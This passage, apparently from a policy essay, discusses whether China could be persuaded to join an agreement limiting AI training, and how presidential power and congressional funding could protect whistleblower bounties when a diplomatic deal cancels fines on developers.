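China would be harder to persuade. According to Stan, licensed American chips were still not reaching it in September 2026, partly because of its own government. In return for accepting AI limits, China might want faster chips or the removal of its companies from American blacklists. The 2025 truce shows that both governments will trade away restrictions they had called essential to national security. But such promises can be short-lived, since each side kept the power to restore its controls within a year or so. An AI bargain would need to last longer, because a country that stopped training would fall behind if the other side cheated.

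Fines could undermine a diplomatic agreement if a developer remained liable after its government had signed. The president can probably prevent that. In 1981, to help end the Iran hostage crisis, the United States suspended Americans' lawsuits against Iran and sent them to an international tribunal, and the Supreme Court upheld this in *Dames & Moore v. Regan*. But informers would know that a president could also give up their bounties in a deal. Congress could reassure them by promising to pay their bounties from public funds whenever a diplomatic agreement cancelled a fine.
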